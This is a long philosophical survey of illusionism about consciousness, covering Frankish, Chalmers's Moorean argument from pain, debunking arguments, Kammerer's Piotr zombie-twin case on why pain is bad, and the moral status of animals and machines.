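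Physicalists who want acquaintance to guarantee that felt qualities exist face a serious difficulty, though Chalmers doesn't, because he already rejects physicalism. Cognitive scientists say that information is available to a person when her brain represents it and makes it widely available for thought and action. Acquaintance seems to require a subject who exists before any of this processing, and Frankish can't see how a physical organism could be such a subject. Prinz, a physicalist, suggests that the neural states that make up an experience are revealed to us simply by being accessible to higher thought. Frankish replies that access to a state that represents a tomato would give someone information about the tomato, not about the intrinsic nature of the state.

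Nida-Rümelin argues that the existence of experience is guaranteed because having an experiential property, such as suffering pain, is the same thing as being aware of having it. Someone who suffers pain doesn't have to introspect or apply a concept to be aware of it, so there is no further step at which an illusion could arise. Frankish answers that, as a physicalist, he regards our sense of direct acquaintance with experience as an illusion. He knows that this won't convince her, and writes that "we are close to bedrock here".

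Nida-Rümelin's conclusion doesn't quite follow. If having pain and being aware of it are the same thing, nobody can have that awareness without the pain. But illusionists say that we only represent ourselves as having the property, which we could do without having it. To rule that out, she has to show that our awareness is direct, which is the point in dispute. A developed theory of introspection might help her, and Beghetto considers one candidate, Anna Giustina's account of "primitive introspection".

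### Chalmers's argument from pain

Chalmers's own argument against illusionism doesn't mention acquaintance:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is correct, nobody ever feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

He calls this a Moorean argument, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. In 1939, Moore offered to prove that an external world exists by holding up his hands and saying that here was one hand and here was another. Such arguments treat a plain fact as more certain than any philosophical theory that contradicts it.

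Chalmers thinks illusionism is false "because it is obvious that people feel pain", but he doesn't think it is absurd. He also rejects the charge that it is incoherent, since illusionists can say that an illusion is a false judgement and not an experience. He thinks philosophers have explored illusionism too little, and says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

Chalmers expects illusionists to reply that their theory predicts people will find it obvious that they feel pain. He says the realist can accept this prediction, because her evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious. He admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side of this exchange and calls the realist's side "foot-stamping", but he thinks the realist is right.

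Illusionists can reject either premise. Chalmers thinks they should reject the first, as Dennett did in a 1978 paper, and say that people register damage and try to stop it but never feel pain. Frankish's account of pain contradicts the second instead. He identifies pains by examples and takes them to be complexes of perceptual sensitivities and dispositions to react. If he is right, people feel pain even though illusionism is true.

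Chalmers objects that we feel pain, and that there is something it is like to be in pain "almost by definition", because to feel pain in the ordinary sense is to experience it. If "pain" is defined phenomenally, the second premise is true, but Frankish can deny the first, because he thinks nobody has ever been in a state with phenomenal quality. For the argument to work, both premises must be secure in the same sense of "feel pain". Chalmers thinks the phenomenal sense will do, because introspection makes it obvious that we feel pain in that sense.

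That last claim is much less obvious than the fact that one has a toothache. Someone with a toothache can be certain that she is in *this* state, and that it is awful, without having a view about whether a functional account could fully capture it. Loginov (2024) reports in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* that Daniel Stoljar defends a similar argument against the charge of begging the question by arguing that people know they are in pain without first deciding whether illusionism is false. He is right about pain as we ordinarily identify it, but it doesn't follow that people know in the same way that pain has the kind of quality illusionists reject.

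Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, concludes that the whole dispute is terminological. The paper reviews the usual definitions of "phenomenal consciousness" and finds none on which realists and illusionists disagree about whether its existence can reasonably be doubted. In Niikawa's view, realists use the term for something whose existence nobody could reasonably doubt, while illusionists use it for something whose existence people can reasonably doubt. This may explain why some realists find illusionism ridiculous, but it doesn't fit Chalmers, who understands what illusionists deny, agrees that they can deny it coherently, and still says that it exists.

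Loginov attacks the second premise by comparing it with the belief Moore relied on, that things like hands can exist when nobody perceives them. Everyone already believes this. Someone who leaves a kettle on the stove and goes to another room assumes it is still there. Chalmers relies on the belief that there is always something it is like to be in pain, in a sense that no functional description captures. Loginov doubts that this is common sense. If a patient tells a doctor that her pain feels like something pricking her from inside, illusionists can accept her description. To express anything more, realists have to point inward and say "*this*", which is not how people ordinarily talk about pain.

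Loginov also argues that because Chalmers grants that illusionism is coherent, he can't treat the link between pain and phenomenal consciousness as a conceptual truth. This argument fails because even if pain is phenomenal by definition, an illusionist can coherently say that nobody feels pain, which is what Chalmers advises illusionists to say.

### Is the premise certain enough?

Kammerer (2022) argues in *How can you be so sure?* that realists can't adequately support the crucial premise, that we have phenomenal experiences, without begging the question. As Loginov sets out the reasoning, Kammerer allows that an appeal to the obvious can defeat a purely philosophical position, such as scepticism about the external world, but not a scientific theory. Nobody can refute relativity by insisting that there is obviously a single fact about which distant events are simultaneous. Since the case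 for illusionism is partly scientific, Kammerer thinks realists need a stronger, "super-Moorean" certainty about phenomenal pain.

Many realists claim to be more certain of their experiences than of the external world. Illusionists can answer by explaining why people would feel this special certainty even if it were misplaced. Realists can then say they are specially certain of their special certainty, and illusionists can try to explain that away too. Kammerer thinks that if this exchange continues, the realist's claim will at some point no longer be part of common sense. The realist will then have to defend it with a controversial theory such as acquaintance, and if that theory already implies that illusionism is false, she has begged the question.

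Loginov replies that comparing illusionism with relativity is not yet justified. Galileo and Einstein made specific predictions that observation later confirmed, and their theories shaped research programmes. Illusionists have nothing comparable, and many scientific approaches to consciousness use qualia. Kammerer could say that scientists would have been right to prefer Einstein's theory for its simplicity alone, but Loginov thinks it much less clear that simplicity favours illusionism.

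This is a good answer to the demand for super-Moorean certainty, at least while illusionists can't agree on how the illusion arises. But it doesn't save Chalmers's argument, because even if ordinary certainty is enough to defeat a philosophical theory, he still has to show that we are certain of pain in the phenomenal sense. Loginov himself thinks common sense doesn't include that certainty.

### Explaining the belief without the experience

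Frankish also argues that we should distrust the belief in phenomenal properties. One of his arguments is a debunking argument, which aims to undermine a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. If causes unrelated to UFOs fully explained why people believe in them, we would have reason to discount that belief. Many opponents of physicalism accept that physical processes in the brain can explain everything people say about their experiences, so a zombie would insist that its pains hurt with as much conviction as we do. Frankish concludes that our own insistence is no evidence that we have phenomenal properties.

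Chalmers's version of the argument has two premises. The first is that our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness, and the second is that beliefs with such an explanation are unjustified. He thinks illusionists have no better argument, and he expects support for illusionism to grow if scientists agree on an explanation of this kind, which they have not yet done.

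His two remarks about acquaintance and belief each give him a reply. If an experience is part of the belief about it, nothing can explain the belief independently of the experience. And if acquaintance justifies the belief, the belief's causes don't affect whether it is justified. He also questions what "independent" means. A neuroscientist could describe the brain processes behind someone's belief that there is a table in the room without mentioning the table. This wouldn't undermine the belief, because the table caused those processes. Similarly, consciousness might play the causal role in the brain processes that lead us to talk about it, even if scientists can describe those processes without mentioning it.

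Chalmers finds this last idea the most promising, but says that nobody has yet worked it out satisfactorily. He also remains uneasy because, if the same brain processes could have occurred without consciousness, it looks like luck that our beliefs about consciousness are true. This is a problem for him because he thinks zombies are possible. It is much less of a problem for a physicalist such as Balog, who can say that a pain is a brain state and causes the belief that it hurts. Frankish recognises this limit, since he offers the debunking argument only against people who take consciousness to be non-physical.

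The argument from anomalousness is meant to persuade physicalists too. Frankish says that when a property resists physical explanation, or shows up from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it is illusory. Phenomenal properties meet both conditions. Loginov, in presenting the argument, notes that other puzzling things, such as dark matter or ball lightning, are different because people can observe them publicly or infer them from public observations. Frankish adds that we could be wrong about phenomenal properties. We have to represent them to think about them, we can't check the representations by introspecting, and scientists don't find the properties when they examine the brain from outside. He infers that we probably are wrong.

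The argument depends on the claim that we could be wrong about the existence of phenomenal experience. Someone who believes we are directly acquainted with our experiences will reject that claim, and Chalmers thinks the existence of pain is more obvious than any consideration in favour of illusionism. The argument has more force against a realist who admits that introspection is fallible, because she needs another explanation of why phenomenal properties seem so unlike anything else in nature.

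### Can a realist explain the gap?

Balog offers such an explanation. However much we learn about the brain, we still seem unable to see why its activity should feel like anything. She traces this explanatory gap to the way we think about experience. On her account, a concept of a present pain contains the pain itself, so it gives us direct and substantial access to the pain, very different from the access neuroscience gives us. One physical state can therefore seem to be two different things. If this is right, the gap gives physicalists no reason to become illusionists.

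Frankish replies that this explains at most why experiences might seem non-physical, not how they could be physical. He thinks a concept could contain a belief. Facts about that belief would also seem separate from facts about the brain, but we wouldn't resist the idea that the belief was physical. He thinks we resist the idea for pain because of what pain seems to be like. Frankish also argues that Balog can't blame everything puzzling about phenomenal character on our concepts, because she holds that experiences have this "very spectacular" character even when nobody is thinking about them.

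It isn't clear that Balog owes Frankish the further explanation he asks for. Prinz argues that scientists infer identities from correlations and partial explanations rather than deducing them, and could do the same for pain and a neural state. Frankish answers that once we accept an identity, we expect to be able to make sense of it, and that a theory that explains everything except the felt quality has missed the main thing. But he concedes in his target article that physicalists can resist illusionism if they are willing to live with an explanatory gap, and says that others may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality". That preference is a reason to look for an illusionist theory, but it doesn't show that Balog is wrong.

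Balog says the choice depends on how much authority we give to introspection and how much to scientific theory. Frankish agrees, and gives more to theory. He says introspection is often unreliable, and he sees no reason why evolution should have given us an accurate picture of our inner states when a useful one would do.

Goff thinks realists can respect science without making experience physical in the usual sense. He defends Russellian monism, which starts from the idea that physics describes only how matter is structured and what it does. On this view, matter must also have some intrinsic nature, and phenomenal properties are that nature. Because physics doesn't describe intrinsic natures, the theory contradicts nothing in physics. It does require extra metaphysical commitments, but Goff thinks introspection justifies them. In his own version, the universe as a whole is conscious.

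Frankish grants that Russellian monism is coherent and need not conflict with science. He objects that its proponents have trouble explaining how subjects combine and how they correspond to organisms, but his main complaint is that the theory explains too little, since it makes no predictions about how anything behaves. He adds that the evidence for it consists of introspective episodes, which people can't compare with one another's or check against their own past ones. Goff regards these as difficulties of method, whereas Frankish thinks they make a shared science of phenomenal properties impossible. He calls the theory a "fifth wheel" that does nothing except support our conviction that we know phenomenal properties directly.

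If that conviction is knowledge, though, supporting it has some value. Goff can accept that phenomenal properties don't help predict how matter behaves, because he introduced them to account for what he takes introspection to reveal. Frankish's complaint persuades only someone who already doubts that introspection reveals these properties.

Frankish discussed how scientists should treat introspective reports in an exchange with Walter Veit in the journal *Adaptive Behavior*. Veit, a philosopher at the University of Reading, argues that consciousness began as a simple way for early animals to evaluate their options as good or bad. Frankish welcomes this approach. He says researchers should take account of introspective reports but should not expect them to reveal the nature of consciousness, just as they do not expect perceptual reports to reveal the nature of our surroundings. He worries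 that Veit sometimes writes as if the feel of a good or bad state moves the animal. Frankish argues that any state with the right effects would do, and that natural selection responds only to effects.

Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, denies that his theory depends on the assumptions Frankish finds in it. He also wants the science of consciousness to depend less on human reports. He would still use human evidence, but thinks it is a less reliable guide to animals more distantly related to us. Yet he has described himself as revising the notion of qualia rather than eliminating it, so someone can refuse to give introspection special authority without calling herself an illusionist. Even Chalmers could accept much of this method. He counts explaining what people say about consciousness among the "easy" problems, which science can solve in the usual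 way, and his evidence against illusionism is pain itself rather than reports of it.

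## If pain has no felt quality, why does suffering matter?

Most people think that pain is bad because of how it feels. Illusionists deny that pain has the felt quality realists believe in, which raises the question of what makes it bad. Strawson argues that if illusionism were true, nobody would ever have suffered. Kammerer, himself an illusionist, asks whether pain would still be as bad as we thought. Balog argues that people who came to believe illusionism would care less about one another.

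### Has anyone ever suffered?

In his essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Strawson writes that if Dennett is right, "no one has ever really suffered", in spite of disease, torture and genocide. He hopes the idea won't convince some future roboticist with great power over our lives. Strawson gives his reasoning in *A hundred years of consciousness* (2019), where he also criticises Frankish by name. Dennett accepts that people suffer, but Strawson says Dennett means only a kind of information processing that a zombie or a robot could also carry out. Strawson argues that zombies and robots don't really suffer, so if our suffering is only this processing, we don't really suffer either.

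Frankish calls it highly uncharitable to read illusionism as denying that pain exists. Illusionism offers an account of what pain is, he says, so it would be false if there were no pain. That account may be badly mistaken, but a mistaken account of pain doesn't imply that nobody is ever in pain.

Strawson's point about robots also fits Dennett better than Frankish. Strawson is thinking of creatures that merely behave like people, such as the machine Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *The Terminator*, and he quotes Dennett endorsing the claim that organisms exactly alike in behaviour are exactly alike psychologically. Frankish identifies pain with what happens inside the organism, and he allows that fine details of the nervous system may matter because of what they do. A robot that yelled and clutched its arm might have none of these internal processes. Frankish must say that an exact physical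 duplicate of a suffering person suffers too, but Strawson should agree, since he takes experience to be wholly physical. Strawson's remaining objection is that Frankish has changed the meaning of "pain".

### Piotr and his zombie twin

A critic can accept that illusionists believe in pain and still object that they have removed what makes it bad. Kammerer, himself an illusionist, raises this objection in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*. He starts with a thesis he calls Phenomenal Value, which says that some ordinary phenomenal properties, such as the felt awfulness of pain, would be enough by themselves to make a situation good or bad. He uses "would" so that illusionists can accept the thesis without believing that such properties exist, just as someone who doesn't believe in dragons can agree that dragons would be frightening.

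To support the thesis, Kammerer imagines a man named Piotr who has phenomenal pain. Every night Piotr wakes up and spends an hour in the most excruciating pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. He then goes back to sleep, with no conscious or unconscious memory of the pain and no change in his psychological dispositions. The case excludes several other things that might make pain bad, such as trauma and aversive behaviour, but Piotr's hour still seems terrible because of how he feels.

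Piotr's zombie twin has the same disease. For an hour each night he is in exactly the same physical and functional state as Piotr. He too judges that everything is awful and longs for it to stop, but he has no phenomenal pain. Kammerer expects some people to pity the twin, and he thinks an illusionist can reasonably say that the twin's state is bad. The argument depends on whether it is as bad as Piotr's. Illusionists believe that everyone who has ever been in pain was like the twin, so if the twin is better off than Piotr, they must accept that real pain is less bad than people think.

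If an illusionist who accepts Phenomenal Value says that the two states are equally bad, then Piotr's felt awfulness and the functional state he shares with his twin must each fully account for the badness of his hour. The two would have to match like this in every pain, mild or severe, which Kammerer calls an "amazing coincidence". He concludes that illusionists who accept Phenomenal Value will very probably have to say that pain is less bad than we thought, which could mean that torture and factory farming are less bad too. They can avoid this by rejecting Phenomenal Value, but then they have to explain why a thesis that almost everyone accepts is false.

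Frankish rejects this, and begins by asking what we do when we imagine Piotr. He recalls the worst pain he has ever had, imagines Piotr in a state like that or worse, and tells himself that the state is irreducibly subjective. He compares this to imagining a creature animated by a vital force, where he pictures a living thing and adds a thought about what keeps it alive. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalls was a complex functional state. He has therefore imagined Piotr in a functional state and added a theoretical gloss, and the twin is in the same state without the gloss. The gloss should make little difference to how bad the state is, because the difficulty of explaining pain isn't what makes it distressing. On this view it is trivial that the twins are equally badly off, so there is no coincidence to explain.

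Frankish grants that the twin's state seems less bad, but he thinks this is because we imagine it differently. Nobody can picture the whole functional organisation of severe pain, so we think of a few desires and judgements instead and rightly conclude that these are not as bad as agony.

Kammerer could object that Frankish hasn't imagined Piotr at all, since Piotr's pain is supposed to be phenomenal, not just thought of as phenomenal. Frankish replies that Piotr and his twin would have the same introspective representations, with the same psychological effects, so Piotr could not detect the difference. If Piotr is instead said to be directly acquainted with his pain, Frankish says he has no idea whether that would be worse, because if illusionism is true, nobody has ever been acquainted with a pain in this way.

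He then argues that phenomenal pain on its own might not seem bad at all. Functional reactions are not irreducibly subjective, so to isolate the phenomenal part of pain we have to remove all of them. Piotr must not be tense or anxious, fix his attention on his body, want relief, or even believe that he is in pain. He would be psychologically like someone free of pain, and yet he would be in agony. Frankish doesn't think he can imagine this. He finds it more plausible that having all the reactions without phenomenal pain would be worse.

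Most of this reply assumes that illusionism is true. Frankish can fairly assume this when answering Kammerer, who is asking what illusionists should believe about value, and he gives illusionists a good reason not to think that pain is less bad than it seemed. But he gives a realist no reason to change her mind about the twin. She will say that the pain she remembers was phenomenal, so the twin lacks what made it terrible.

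Frankish's attempt to isolate phenomenal pain from our reactions to it might persuade a realist, since she can try it for herself. But she may think that fear, tension and the longing for relief have felt qualities too. If so, she can imagine removing the functional reactions while keeping those feelings, and someone who feels terrified and desperate is badly off even if nothing in his thinking shows it. Frankish's argument also depends on treating phenomenal pain as irreducibly subjective. He notes that Kammerer doesn't define it that way, and a physicalist realist who doesn't define it that way either can count some of the reactions as part of the felt pain. Still, the exercise poses some difficulty for the realist, because much of what she would cite to explain why agony is so terrible also appears in a functional account.

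### Badness or only aversion?

Realists can say that pain is bad because it has an intrinsic nastiness, which introspection reveals. Frankish thinks instead that its badness lies in a set of reactions, which evolved because they teach creatures to avoid harm. Someone in severe pain has a powerful sense that something is harming part of her body. It seizes her attention, disturbs her thoughts and activities, and creates an overwhelming desire for relief. She is helpless, restless, anxious and afraid. Frankish thinks these reactions make up the pain, so he still calls it intrinsically bad, meaning bad in itself rather than because of what it leads to.

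This explains why we try to avoid pain, but it is less clear that it explains why pain is bad. Someone could accept everything on Frankish's list and still ask why it is bad for a creature to be in a state it is built to escape. A robot vacuum cleaner backs away from a staircase, and nobody thinks the staircase is bad for it. Frankish can answer that the vacuum cleaner has almost none of the reactions he describes, but adding more of them helps only if such reactions matter. He also says that we are justified in believing that pain is bad because the features that make it bad reliably produce that belief, but this too assumes that the reactions are what make pain bad.

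The realist also has trouble explaining why suffering matters. Asked why it is bad to feel awful, she will probably say that it is obvious to anyone who has felt it. Frankish thinks this appeal to direct acquaintance with badness is little better than admitting that she has no substantive answer. She can reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that the awfulness of agony is a better place to stop than a list of its effects on attention and desire.

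In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer describes a principle that could help Frankish. On this principle, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants the pain to stop and it doesn't. Kammerer suggests that we care about satisfying desires because things start to matter to a creature once it desires them. Frankish already includes the desire for relief in his account, so he could adopt the principle, although the desire would then explain most of why pain is bad. Balog would reject the principle. She argues that basing value on desires, understood as dispositions, changes our concept of value, since we understand what matters through our experience of suffering and flourishing.

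Kammerer also doubts that illusionists can remain as confident that pain is bad. He says we are surer of this than of most moral claims because we think anyone who attends to a pain can tell that it is bad. But if introspection misrepresents pain, it is a poor guide to whether pain is bad. Frankish says we can all agree that pains are paradigm examples of bad states, whatever makes them bad. If people agree only because introspection seems to show them that pains are bad, illusionists need some other reason to believe it. This is a harder problem for Frankish than the case of the twins, because he can't answer it by pointing out that we are imagining phenomenal pain wrongly.

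### Would believing illusionism make people care less?

Balog fears that people who accept illusionism will come to see human beings as most of us see robots, as unfeeling machines with no moral status. She illustrates this with Zombie-Mary, a character named after the scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Zombie-Mary is superintelligent but has no feelings or experiences. When she sees a roadside accident, she feels no horror, sadness or even morbid curiosity. She may know a great deal about human brains, but Balog says she can't understand the badness of pain, because moral concepts depend on experiential ones such as suffering. Balog argues that if illusionists are right, we are all like Zombie-Mary in having no feelings and in being deluded when we claim to understand why pain is bad.

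It isn't clear, though, what Zombie-Mary is like. Balog says that she has no gut reaction to the accident, but also that she is a physical duplicate of Jackson's Mary, who is an ordinary woman apart from her extraordinary knowledge. Such a duplicate would turn pale and run to help. If Zombie-Mary doesn't do this and has no inner reactions, she isn't like us on anyone's view, and Frankish can agree that she is missing something morally important. If she has all our reactions, it is much less obvious that she knows nothing of value. Balog can insist that the reactions don't count without phenomenal feeling, but an illusionist will deny that, and the story gives no new reason to accept it.

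Balog also suggests that believing illusionism might lead to less empathy and care. In support, she cites a 2007 *Science* study of mind perception by Gray, Gray and Wegner. As she reports it, they found that people want to avoid harming other creatures to the degree that they think those creatures are capable of experience.

That result doesn't test her prediction, because it concerns how much experience people attribute to others, and illusionists say that people and animals have experiences. It would support Balog only if people who accepted illusionism then attributed less experience to others, perhaps because they misunderstood the theory. To test her prediction, researchers would have to change what some people believe about phenomenal properties and see whether they then treated anyone differently.

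Balog mentions other studies that link belief in the soul with helping others and a sense of meaning. She speculates that the link may exist because believers in the soul are not illusionists. But many people who reject the soul, including Balog, are not illusionists either, so the correlation doesn't show that illusionism makes the difference. She doesn't think the benefits of believing in the soul are a reason to believe in it, and she accepts that if illusionism were true, we would have to live with its harmful moral effects.

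Frankish replies that people use everyday talk of feelings to keep track of something hugely important, which is what events mean for them. He doesn't want anyone to give up such talk. In his 2016 reply to Balog, he called phenomenal language a "dramatic idiom", a phrase he took from the philosopher W. V. Quine.

Balog points out that Frankish's target article suggested that cognitive science should replace talk of phenomenal properties with talk of quasi-phenomenal ones. This is consistent with keeping talk of phenomenal properties in everyday life, just as an astronomer can admire a sunset without believing that the sun moves round the earth. But Balog doubts that belief in phenomenal consciousness could keep its role in our lives once we thought that phenomenal consciousness was an illusion.

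Frankish has a good answer about a person's own pain, because the illusion persists and believing in illusionism doesn't make pain less distressing. Sympathy for other people may be easier to lose, since it depends partly on what we believe about them. In 2016 Frankish, citing Humphrey, allowed that the belief that our inner lives are metaphysically special may play an important role in social interaction. If it does, giving it up might do harm. He said then that worries about losing sympathy were misconceived but deserved detailed assessment.

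### Animals, machines and "consciousness space"

Frankish thinks illusionism would improve our treatment of other creatures. If phenomenal properties exist only for their subject, we can only look for physical features we believe accompany them. Some theorists find such features only in humans, others in every particle, and Frankish says no experiment could decide between them. Evolution also could not have made our moral instincts sensitive to private properties, only to their physical correlates. He compares this view to an economics in which the real value of goods is a hidden essence that their prices need not reflect.

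Frankish also argues that realists must draw a sharp line between creatures that have an inner life, however dim, and creatures that have none. If phenomenal consciousness is what gives creatures intrinsic value, there must also be a sharp moral line between those that have such value and those that don't. Frankish thinks that such lines are rare in biology, and that looking for one invites religious or political speculation about where it falls.

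Illusionists can instead treat consciousness as a large set of abilities that come in degrees. Frankish proposes that scientists study how a creature responds to a standard range of stimuli, build a profile of its experiences, and place it in a "consciousness space" alongside the profiles of other creatures. We could then ask how we should care about a creature, rather than whether we should. The ability to introspect would not create a new sharp line between creatures, because on Frankish's view the illusion of phenomenal consciousness doesn't give experiences their value. A creature that can reflect on its pain may suffer more by worrying about its health, or find comfort that other creatures can't, but pain is bad whether or not a creature can reflect on it.

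Frankish says little about artificial intelligence in the 2024 article, where he lists AIs with insects and aliens as beings whose consciousness we can't currently judge. In 2016 he predicted that humanoid robots would give people conflicting intuitions, because the robots would seem conscious when people interacted with them but not when they thought about how the robots were made and worked. He thought this might lead people to revise or replace their concept of consciousness.

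Realists can accept the research that Frankish describes, and he acknowledges that some of them have already proposed detailed consciousness profiles for animals. They treat a profile as evidence about a creature's experience, whereas he treats it as a description of the experience itself. If realists are right that felt quality is what matters morally, even a complete profile would not settle whether the creature has any. Frankish has replaced their question with one that science can answer, but this doesn't show that theirs was the wrong one. Realists can also accept a sharp line between creatures that have experience and those that don't without thinking that much depends on it, because a creature with the faintest possible experience might matter only very slightly.

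Physicalist realists may not be committed to a sharp line between conscious and unconscious processes. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, illustrates this with the theory that a state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its other systems. Some animals might broadcast information without having a cortex, and an artificial mind might do it without a language system to receive the broadcast. If physicalism is true, there may be no fact about whether these processes are similar enough to ours to count as conscious, in which case people would have to decide whether to call them conscious.

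Kammerer thinks moral status can't depend on a decision of that kind. He concludes that sentience, the capacity for phenomenal states, can't be the "magic bullet" that separates the creatures that matter most from the rest. He says the same of quasi-phenomenal states, so illusionists can't use those instead. Realists who reject physicalism, as Chalmers does, can avoid this conclusion by holding that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious, even if we can't discover it.

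Leonard Dung, who has also defended illusionism, objects that our concept of consciousness may include enough functional conditions to pick out a single property, which creatures would then clearly have or lack. He also defends the view that consciousness sometimes contributes to value. Kammerer replies that this second claim is too weak to help with practical questions, because we could accept it and still not know whether a phenomenal pain is worse than a very similar non-phenomenal state.

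Frankish and Kammerer both want to stop looking for a single property that separates the creatures that matter from those that don't, but they could still disagree about particular cases. Kammerer is attracted to an ethics based on desires, which range from the simple preferences some researchers attribute to bacteria to the way people care about each other. Suppose a machine had desires in this functional sense but hardly any of the anxiety, distress and bodily disturbance that Frankish finds in pain. A desire-based ethics would give us a reason not to frustrate those desires. Frankish could place the machine in consciousness space, but he admits that research alone can't tell us how much weight to give other creatures' suffering.
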